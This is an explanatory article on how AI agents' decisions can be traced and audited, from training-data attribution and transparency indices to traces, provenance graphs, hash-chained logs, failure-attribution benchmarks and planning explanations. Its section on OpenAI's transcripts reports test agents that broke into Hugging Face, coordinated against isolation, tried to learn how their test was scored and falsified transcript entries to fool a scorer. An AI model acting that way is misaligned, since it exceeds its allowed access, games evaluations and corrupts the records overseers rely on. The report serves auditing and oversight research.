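An auditor could use the fingerprint from the log of a refused application to find out which policy and tool description the agent had that day. The auditor could also check the "tests" row to see whether the lender had switched models since the trial.

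The first row is the weakest. The lender can compute a hash of its own instructions, but it can't access the supplier's parameters and has to trust the version name. It could check for changes itself by regularly sending the model the same questions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proposes using questions for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because even a tiny change to the model can shift which one it gives. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. It detects that the model has changed, but not what changed or whether the change affects the agent's decisions.

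### Can an output be tied to its training data?

Suppose the agent refuses someone and writes that "people on short contracts are a poor risk". The lender's policy doesn't include this claim, and the developers suspect that the language model learned it in training. They want to know which documents it came from.

In principle, they could remove one document from the training data, train the model again and see whether the sentence became less likely. They would have to repeat this for every document, which is impossible with billions of them. Influence functions are a way to estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

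*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′, θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

- *z* is a training document, and *z*′ is the output the developers want to trace.
- θ stands for the parameters of the finished model.
- *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the text *z*.
- ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. It has one entry for each parameter, which shows how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.
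- ᵀ turns the first gradient on its side, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how the gradients themselves change as the parameters move. It is an average over all *n* training documents: *H* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇²*L*(*z*ᵢ, θ). *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient for *z* shows how the document pulls on the parameters. Multiplying it by *H*⁻¹ gives the direction in which the parameters would move if the document counted slightly less in training. The gradient for *z*′ then shows how that move would affect the model's prediction of the output. If a model has one parameter, the gradients are 0.4 for *z* and 0.5 for *z*′, and *H* is 2, the score is 0.5 × ½ × 0.4 = 0.1. A positive score means the model would predict the output less well if the document counted for less, so the document helped to produce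 it.

The formula assumes that training ended at a point where any small change to the parameters would increase the average loss. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this usually isn't true of neural networks. The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to invert, so researchers use approximations. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported poor results on various tasks and suggested that earlier successes were due more to the choice of cases than to accurate calculation.

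Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on models they trained themselves. They took a grammatical pattern, such as the use of "himself" in "the boy hurt himself", and trained one model on all the data and another on the same data with the sentences containing the pattern removed. If only the first model learned the pattern, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good method should give those sentences high scores. They did the same with facts, such as which country a city is the capital of.

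On the largest dataset, up to 86% of the ten top-scoring sentences came from the right set for one pattern ("there are few cars"), but only up to 30% did for "himself" and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time, but it did worse than the best influence method on most other tests.

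These scores also came from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the pattern. Developers investigating a real output seldom have such a pair, and the method needed one for two of the four patterns. The models were small and learned from at most 5.6 billion word fragments.

Text matching is simpler. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's training data for passages that appear word for word in the model's answer. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion word fragments. The tool can search all of this in under five seconds because its makers have already sorted the text alphabetically from every starting position, so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

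The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear in the training data. It keeps about one passage for every twenty word fragments in the answer, choosing those made up of rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and lists the most relevant first. When OLMo wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same words in OLMo's training data, and a user could open the original web page to judge whether it was reliable. An expert rated an early version on 98 conversations and gave the top documents an average relevance score of 1.9 out of 3.

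Small changes in wording can defeat this method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a longer piece of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the code's true source first.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. Suppose the lender's agent writes "your debts exceed 40% of your income", and a search finds the same sentence on a foreign bank's website. The agent more likely wrote it because it had been given the lender's policy. The model could also have learned the phrase from many other pages, in which case removing this one would make no difference.

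The experiment with facts shows how much training data can overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". The model trained on Wikipedia still got 17.3% of the facts right, down from 20.5%. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses from related text, but the sentences that stated a fact most directly were often not essential.

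Influence functions are meant to identify causes, but they only estimate them, and different methods can give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. If a newspaper accused a supplier of using its articles, the supplier would have an obvious reason to do this.

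### How complete are the records?

Most companies disclose little about how they make their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on 100 points of information, from the sources of their data to their policies for users. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each item separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

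The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers made many of the criteria stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

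Training data was the weakest area. Companies scored 15% on average for disclosing its size, languages, subjects and availability, and eight of the 13 scored zero. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer. All 13 published a log of changes to their models, but six had no public rules for naming and retiring versions. The lender would need those rules for the first row of its manifest. The index covers only what companies make public, and they may keep better records internally or share more with customers.

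Documentation of agents has a similar gap. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally gave ample detail about what their agents could do but limited information about safety and risk management.

Openly shared models are easier to examine, but information about them often gets lost as they pass from one developer to the next. Jewitt and colleagues followed 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application, using the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. They looked at the chains in which every part had a permissive licence, which lets others use the work freely if they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. In these chains, 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. When a dataset had complete documents, only 28% of the models trained on it kept its copyright notice. When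 a model had complete documents, only 6% of the applications kept its notice.

The actual situation is probably worse, because researchers can follow only the chains that developers disclose. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

The figure is higher among more popular models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. About 39% of the bills named a dataset and 73% named a licence. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but much of that came from basic fields such as the model's name, which every bill contained. The average for documentation of the model itself was under 20%. The tool may be responsible for some of the gaps. For example, none of the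 bills stated which standards the model complied with.

A January 2026 survey by Hohensinner and colleagues reviewed 95 publications from 2016 to March 2025. It concludes that training destroys the link between data and model unless developers preserve it, because parameters don't record which documents shaped them. One study it covers examined logging in 110 open-source machine learning projects and found the most logging code in the training stage and the least in deployment. A lender with software like that would know far more about how its model was trained than about how the model handled an application. The survey also names changing instructions and silent model updates as unsolved problems. Its search ended just before OLMoTrace came out, but that tool's text matching doesn't restore the link between data and model.

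### Cost, secrecy and unread documents

Developers object that this documentation takes time they don't have. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy. Software can do some of the work, as Erfan and colleagues showed by generating nearly 98,000 bills of materials, but it can't supply facts that nobody wrote down. Signing can also be burdensome, because some models are larger than a terabyte and each change requires a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing the hashes on the same chips that run the model and rechecking only the parts that changed.

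Cost doesn't explain most of the differences between companies. IBM scored 95 for a model that it estimates cost about $10 million to build, which is little for a large AI company. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, although another company told the researchers that this kind of transparency doesn't suit such firms.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide their data, and that some companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage. A developer could publish a hash of its dataset without publishing the data. An auditor with access to the original dataset could then detect whether the developer had later swapped it. Erfan and colleagues mention AICert, a system that goes further by using secure hardware to produce evidence that a model came from a particular dataset and training configuration.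 Neither method would reveal the contents of the data to the public.

The third objection is that nobody checks these documents, which is largely true of signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that users still have to set up the checks on downloaded models by hand. The paper describes software that can check the signature automatically before a model starts. Erfan and colleagues describe another approach, AIBoMGen, which leaves less for people to write by producing a signed bill of materials while the model is training.

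*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic "gates" that block a new model version until it passes the deployer's own tests. The lender could rerun a few hundred old applications and have someone review every decision that changed. That would work only if the supplier announced the update and kept the old version available during testing. The tests would also have to include some out-of-date bureau records, or the new version could pass every test and still refuse the same applicant.

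## How is an agent's run recorded?

When an applicant complains about a refusal, the lender has to look up the agent's run, which may be months old. The lender will find only what its engineers had set the software to record, and it can rely on that record only if nobody has changed it since.

### Traces and spans

Engineers were recording the runs of ordinary software long before anyone built agents on language models. An order on a shopping site may pass through a dozen programs. To find out which one was slow or failed, engineers have each program write spans. A span is a record of a single operation, with a name, a start time, an end time and other details. It also identifies the operation that started it, so software can put the spans together into a tree, which is the trace. For the refused loan, the tree might look like this:

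- Run the loan agent (23 seconds)
  - Call the language model, which asks for the applicant's debts (3 seconds)
  - Query the credit bureau (2 seconds)
  - Call the language model, which asks for the lending policy (3 seconds)
  - Retrieve the lending policy (1 second)
  - Call the language model, which asks for the ratio (4 seconds)
  - Calculate the ratio (1 second)
  - Call the language model, which writes the refusal (9 seconds)

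Tools from different companies can read each other's traces only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes such names for software in general and is now adding them for AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the span for one call to a model. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover creating an agent, running it, running a fixed workflow and using a tool.

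These conventions are unfinished, and OpenTelemetry still gives them the status "Development". Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's supplier, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents. OpenTelemetry also tells the makers of existing tools not to switch to newer names by default. A lender that searched its logs for one supplier's model using the new field name could therefore miss every run that an older tool had recorded.

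Even with perfect names, the tree shows only which operation started which, and when, so a reader can't tell from it that the 45% came from the bureau's figure.

### From a log to a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such connections in 2013. Its model, PROV, describes entities, such as documents and figures; activities, which use entities and produce new ones; and agents, which are responsible for what happens. A PROV agent can be a person or any program, not only an AI agent. In PROV's terms, the calculation is an activity that used the bureau's record and generated the ratio, and the ratio was derived from the record.

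Wang and colleagues adapt PROV to AI agents. They divide a trace into evidence units, whose content can be compared with other content, and execution units, which are events with an actor and a time. The bureau's reply is an evidence unit and the query is an execution unit. An ordinary log often puts both into one entry. The graph separates them because only the reply can be true or false.

Nine relations, grouped into four families, connect these units. Software can log some automatically, a person or a model has to infer others afterwards, and the agent may declare some itself.

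| Family | Relation | Example from the loan | Where the relation comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | The bureau's figure and the stated income, if true, justify the claim that debts are 45% of income | Inferred or declared |
| | Contradict | A notice that the loan was repaid and the bureau's record can't both be right | Inferred or declared |
| | Invalidate | After the notice, nobody may rely on the 45% | Inferred or declared |
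| Content derivation | Derive | The 45% comes from the figures 1,350 and 3,000 | Inferred or declared |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | The arrival of the application made the agent query the bureau | Logged or inferred |
| | Depend on | With a ratio of 35%, the agent would have written a different letter | Inferred |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The calculation received the bureau's figure | Logged |
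| | Generate | The calculation produced the 45% | Logged |
| | Update | A corrected decision replaces the refusal | Logged or inferred |

Suppose that two days after the refusal, the applicant's old bank sends the lender a notice confirming that the applicant had repaid the loan before applying. The part of the graph that matters then looks like this:

- bureau query → *generates* → bureau's record (1,350)
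- calculation → *uses* → bureau's record (1,350)
- calculation → *generates* → ratio (45%)
- bureau's record (1,350) → *is the origin of* → ratio (45%)
- repayment notice ↔ *contradicts* ↔ bureau's record (1,350)
- repayment notice → *invalidates* → ratio (45%)

The contradiction is mutual and doesn't settle which document is right. Invalidation does settle that, so Wang and colleagues set conditions for it. The notice must be later than the claim it invalidates and at least as authoritative as the evidence behind that claim. A notice from the bank that made the loan should qualify. In their scheme, new evidence can invalidate a claim, an item in the agent's memory or a step, but not another source document, so the last arrow points to the ratio. The ratio stays in the graph with its new status, so an auditor can still see what the agent relied on that day.

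The graph would have looked faultless until the notice arrived, because "support" means that one item would justify another if the first were true, and payments of 1,350 do justify a ratio of 45%. A provenance graph can't show that a source is wrong, but once the lender learns of the error, it can use the graph to find everything else derived from the same record, such as a credit card limit that another of its agents set for the same customer.

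### Logged, inferred and declared relations

The software around the model passes the bureau's record to the next step and receives the result, so it can log "use" and "generate" without interpretation. But much of what a step receives may not affect its result. If the record includes the late phone bill, for instance, only a rerun without the bill can show whether the refusal depended on it.

Deciding whether evidence supports a claim also takes judgement, and two careful readers may disagree. Wang and colleagues therefore want anyone who records such judgements to set the standard for support beforehand and report how often the judges agreed.

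A decision can also depend on a fact that does not support it. If the late phone bill did change the decision but was not a ground for refusal under the lender's policy, the correct graph shows dependence without support. An auditor could see from the graph that the bill influenced the decision without justifying it.

Declared relations are the weakest. If the agent writes "I refused because the bureau reports payments of 1,350", the only evidence for the relation is the agent's own word. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on an item in its memory that it never mentions. They keep declared relations separate from those that a judge has confirmed, so that someone can count the citations that don't support what the agent said. The log can expose some false declarations, since an agent can't have consulted a policy document during the run if it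 never received it. But if the agent did receive the document, the log doesn't show that the document was its reason.

Wang and colleagues would have the lender keep its log at the level of steps and spend its money on the ability to rerun them and on a procedure for judging support. They advise against meeting a demand for auditability by logging everything in finer detail, down to each word fragment. However detailed the log, a record that the agent used a piece of information doesn't establish that its conclusion depends on that information or is supported by it.

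### Who could have changed the log?

If the applicant sues, the lender could quietly edit the log entry that holds the bureau's reply. Wang and colleagues found no protection against such edits in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. They consider such logs good enough for debugging, where the same people keep and read the log, but not for an audit.

A hash chain makes edits detectable. The software computes a hash for each entry in the log, much as developers do for a model's file before they sign it, and each hash also covers the one before it:

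*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry in the log, *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. If the bureau's reply is the third entry, editing it changes *h*₃. Because *h*₃ is used to compute *h*₄, *h*₄ changes too, and so does every later hash. Anyone who recomputes the chain and compares it with the stored hashes will see that they stop matching at the third entry.

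The lender could get around this by recomputing the stored hashes too, since the function *H* is public. The new chain would be consistent with the false entry. The lender could also cut off the last few entries, because what remains is still a valid chain. An outsider therefore has little reason to trust the chain unless someone other than the lender holds the latest hash. If the lender sends it to an auditor every evening, any later edit to that day's entries will produce a final hash that differs from the auditor's copy. The auditor doesn't need to see the entries to compare the hashes. An edit made before the evening would go unnoticed, so the lender should send the hash often.

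The chain protects whatever the software wrote, so it would preserve the bureau's out-of-date figure as securely as a correct one. If the software never logged an event, the chain has no gap where the event should be.

The idea of a protected record for machines predates today's agents. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that robots and other autonomous systems should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store what the machine sensed and relevant data about its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why it had caused an accident. They considered such a record essential for establishing who was responsible. Aviation also relies on crash investigators who are independent of the airline, and a recorder alone does not provide them.

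### How well can anyone find the faulty step?

Even when a trace is complete and protected, someone must still be able to use it to find the mistake. Since 2025, researchers have tested this with collections of failed runs in which people have marked the errors. The best known is Who&When, which *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs from two systems built on the model GPT-4o, each labelled with the first decisive error. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent got that step right.

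*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on these runs with three current language models. The paper's own method has a model identify which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and picks the decisive one. In one run, one agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly chose step 16. It made more mistakes when the researchers removed the links between steps, which is some evidence that a provenance graph helps to find errors.

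The table shows how often two of the methods named exactly the right step. The ranges cover the three models.

| Method | Who&When: 184 failed runs | Who&When Pro: 300 runs with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the whole trace once | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 49–53% | 76–80% |

On Who&When, a single reading gave an answer within three steps of the right one in 61% to 73% of runs, about as often as the more elaborate method did. That may be close enough for a developer, but it wouldn't be enough to decide whether the lender or the bureau was at fault, because the query and the calculation are only a few steps apart.

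*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) provides a baseline for the low scores. On 126 of the Who&When runs, always naming the first step, without reading anything, was right 15.9% of the time. The paper compared ten published results with rules of this kind, and six were clearly better than the rules.

The high scores on Who&When Pro should be read with more caution. According to *CatchBench* (2026), this newer collection has 12,326 runs, in which researchers deliberately introduced the errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planting errors can leave clues to where they are. They trained a simple program that reads the words of each step without comparing steps. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs from one of the collection's agent systems, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8%. In that system,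 the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained models on these runs that scored nearly 100%, but the scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when they filled in the missing reasoning.

Models without such training hardly used this clue, and no one has shown that Deng and colleagues' method relies on it. But a planted error may be easier to spot than a real one. In another collection, Xu and Gao's word-based program scored 66% on planted errors to GPT-4.1's 48%, but 20% on natural ones to GPT-4.1's 55%. The lender's agent makes natural errors, so the Who&When column is the better guide. *ReCast* (2026) reports similar difficulty with recent models that went through runs step by step. They named the right step 11% to 32% of the time on Who&When and TraceElephant, a newer collection from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

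Real runs often contain several errors. TRAIL, also from 2025, has 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, an average of nearly six per trace. When its creators, Deshpande and colleagues, tested language models on it that year, the best scored only 11% on identifying both the location and the type of the errors.

Nobody knows how well people identify the step that caused a failure, since these tests treat people's labels as the right answers. People seem to find the work hard. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gave human annotators the answers of three language models to start from, because the failed runs were so long and difficult, and the annotators may have leaned towards those answers. They also judged from the trace alone, without having to rerun anything, so their labels are themselves inferred.

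Another limit is that a failed run may have no faulty step to find. In the wrong loan refusal, the agent read the record and calculated correctly, so there may be no such step unless failing to check the record's age counts as one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* started with 100 other failed runs and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. The loan refusal might well have been excluded for the same reason.

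Wang and colleagues looked at a wider range of tests, including ones for citations, memory and attacks on agents. None of the 25 entries in their catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory to the final answer, its effects and the repair of mistakes. None includes a complete trace with all the relations marked, partly because several different graphs can be defensible for the same run. The researchers chose and rated the tests without an independent second rater, so another team might rate some entries differently.

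### Reading 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't aware of the attack while it was happening. The agents' actions were in the logs, but a person or program has to be reading the logs to notice an attack from them.

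OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days at the company. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their two main sources: more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

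From these records, the researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of two models. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the researchers could see how agents handed out tasks and when the attack began and wound down. They also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, not to steal the answers. That conclusion is less certain because it is based largely on what the agents wrote about their own reasons.

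METR could also estimate how much was missing from the transcripts by comparing them with the board, which is normally impossible with only one record. The researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, but contained only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps. Individual actions also had no timestamps, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

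Some of the entries were false. The agents believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious trials, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

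A hash chain wouldn't have caught these entries, because they were already false when the software logged them. It could have helped show whether agents changed old messages on the message board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed old messages but can't rule it out. The researchers could have checked if a computer out of the agents' reach had held the latest hash.

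The largest uncertainty came from the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that took a while to notice. One overlooked a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

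The researchers couldn't question or rerun the other model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they had records but couldn't test what would have happened under different conditions. They had also agreed to investigate only events up to 13 July, although agents later compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report says so.

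Several readers on the forum LessWrong who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought these terms were too restrictive. One argued that an inquiry can't be independent if the company under investigation can edit the report and decide whether to invite the researchers back, and wanted the kind of access that official investigators of American air crashes have. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data when the first set proved incomplete. The report supports both views, since the extra access made its findings much stronger but OpenAI decided whether to grant it.

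### Storage, reading and privacy

Text takes little storage. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had five million word fragments, at about four bytes each, together they would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Screenshots and the saved states needed for reruns take far more space. In METR's case, the main expense was reading the transcripts. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free of charge. That is around $300 per transcript, which is more than a lender would earn on many loans.

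Privacy is harder to protect. Wang and colleagues warn that traces can become a security risk because they can collect personal data, confidential documents and passwords. The lender's trace contains the bureau's full record of the applicant's debts, which engineers can see when they search the trace for software faults. The lender could restrict access, encrypt the entries and delete them when its legal duty to keep them ends.

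It could also store less, for example by keeping a link to the bureau's record instead of a copy. But if the bureau corrected its record after a complaint, the link would lead to payments of 1,050, and the evidence of what the agent had seen would be gone.

Deletion also conflicts with the hash chain, since removing an entry breaks the chain just as tampering would. One solution is to build the chain from a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself. The lender can then erase the applicant's data, keep its hash and still prove that the rest of the log is intact. An auditor would know that an entry had existed, but could no longer read the figure that led to the refusal.

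## How can an agent be built or tested so that its reasons can be given?

The trace of the refused loan lists everything the agent read, but not which of those things made it refuse. Engineers can address this in advance by building the agent so that its decisions pass through steps a person can check. After the refusal, they can also look for the cause by changing an input and running the agent again, or by examining what happened inside the model.

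### Reading the reason off a goal tree

Long before language models, programmers built agents and specified the possible reasons for the agents' actions. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it is meant to achieve (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). Its goals and plans form a tree. A goal branches into different ways of reaching it, each with a condition for its use, and the branches end in single actions.

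Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use the example of getting coffee at a university. The kitchen has bad coffee that is free to anyone with a staff card. A colleague called Ann makes good coffee in her office, if she is there. The shop sells very good coffee. If the agent goes to the shop and someone asks why, a program collects the answer from the tree:

- the goal above the action (it wanted coffee from the shop)
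- the condition on the option it chose (it had money)
- the options it couldn't use (Ann was out)
- the options it could have used but ranked lower (it preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's)

Winikoff and colleagues call the last kind of reason a "valuing", borrowing the term from the psychologist Bertram Malle. The program can also report that one action prepared for another, or that the agent had already tried something else and failed. Such an answer is accurate by design, because the agent chose the shop by checking the same conditions and preferences that the answer cites.

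People seem to want explanations to include the preferences. When 109 people ranked five explanations of the agent's behaviour, their two favourites both included preferences. One combined them with beliefs, and the other compared the coffee with the alternatives in concrete terms. A second survey supported this finding. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko add that explanations with a single factor seem too short.

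Full explanations can also be too long. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens them by explaining only why the agent did one thing instead of another. A full answer to why the agent fetched its own staff card has six parts, including Ann's absence and a preference for the kitchen's coffee over the shop's. The answer to why it didn't borrow a colleague's card has only two of those parts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the contrastive answers stayed about the same length as the full ones grew longer.

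Winikoff then tested both kinds on 104 people, who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. People trusted the systems more after contrastive explanations than after full ones. The median scores out of 5 were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced clearly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. Since the systems had behaved sensibly, the study can't show whether explanations help people notice mistakes, as a loan officer needs to do.

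Suppose the lender's agent had a goal tree with two options, approve and refuse. It could correctly explain that it refused because it believed the ratio was 45%, above the 40% limit. But it could not explain why it hadn't asked for recent bank statements, because the method compares an action only with alternatives in the tree. The loan officer would at least learn that the programmers had left that option out.

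Whoever writes the tree cannot foresee every form an application might take. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes hybrids that keep the BDI structure but state beliefs in ordinary language. A language model updates the beliefs, and another model checks whether they satisfy the condition for a plan. The tree still shows which condition led to the refusal, but not why the second model counted that condition as met.

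### When a plan looks wrong to the person watching

Researchers in automated planning use "explicable" differently. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) applies the word to plans that people can easily understand, and trains a program on people's labels for a robot's actions so that it can score new plans. A robot can be explicable in this sense just by doing what people expect, whereas the ethical principle also requires a reason for what it does and someone who answers for it.

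A robot that always did the expected thing would often have to act inefficiently. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, therefore let it keep its best plan and correct what the observer believes. Let *R* be the robot's own model of its task and *H* the observer's picture of that model. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π according to a model *M*, and best(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The observer finds the plan odd when

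*C*(π, *R*) = best(*R*), but *C*(π, *H*) > best(*H*).

An explanation is a set of true corrections *E* to the observer's picture. The program searches for the smallest set that makes the plan the best one there too:

*C*(π, *H* + *E*) = best(*H* + *E*).

Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may fall over. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck in its arm and drive off, and wonders why it tucked in its arm. That person is missing three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. The first fact is enough to make the plan look right. But if the person later learned only the second, they would expect a separate step for lowering the body, and the plan would look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues also define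 a longer kind of explanation, which still holds if the person later learns more of the missing facts.

For the loan, the applicant believes the payments are 1,050 and expects an approval. The smallest correction that explains the refusal is that the bureau reports 1,350. In this case, though, the applicant's figure was correct, not the agent's. Chakraborti and colleagues recognize that a person may dispute a correction and try to change the robot's model instead. A lender should therefore write "the bureau reports payments of 1,350" rather than "your payments are 1,350", which would lead applicants to look for the mistake in their own records.

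*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with a nearly identical title, reports tests of this on people. In one part, 27 people with out-of-date maps of a disaster site judged whether a robot had taken the best route. Those who asked for corrections to their map usually judged correctly. Participants asked less often when the robot took the route they would expect from their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. Those expected routes had an average plan cost of 16, against 5.5 for the robot's best plans. In another part, people had to explain routes to a teammate with a faulty map. They mostly listed every difference between the maps, but when the researchers asked them to be brief, most gave only the corrections that mattered.

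When the task used a map, the researchers knew exactly what the other person believed. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home, and its method uses a language model to guess the user's beliefs from their question. Several corrections to the user's beliefs can also be equally small, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that optimal planning is undecidable for systems that mix continuous quantities with separate steps, which means that finding the best plan can't be guaranteed, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

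*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a way to explain plans without guessing what the person believes. If the person asks why the planner didn't do something else, the planner adds that alternative as a constraint and plans again. The person can then compare the two plans.

### Moving the decision into checkable steps

A language model has no tree of reasons to consult, but developers can limit what they let it decide. The lender could rebuild its agent like this:

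1. The model reads the application and the bureau's record and returns the income and the debt payments, each with the exact words it took them from.
2. Ordinary code checks that those words occur in the documents.
3. The code divides one figure by the other and compares the result with 40%.
4. The code chooses the outcome and fills in the letter.

The late phone bill could now affect the outcome only by making the model misreport one of the two figures, an error anyone could check for. The fourth step is essential because, if the code computed the ratio but the model still read the whole file and wrote the decision, the ratio would be only one of the things that might have influenced the decision.

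*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for checking doctors' bills. A program checks whether a billing code exists, how often a doctor may charge for it and which other codes it excludes. A language model judges whether the medical notes show that the treatment took place, and must quote them. If it supplies no valid quote, the program rejects its judgement. A fixed rule determines the final result from the recorded findings.

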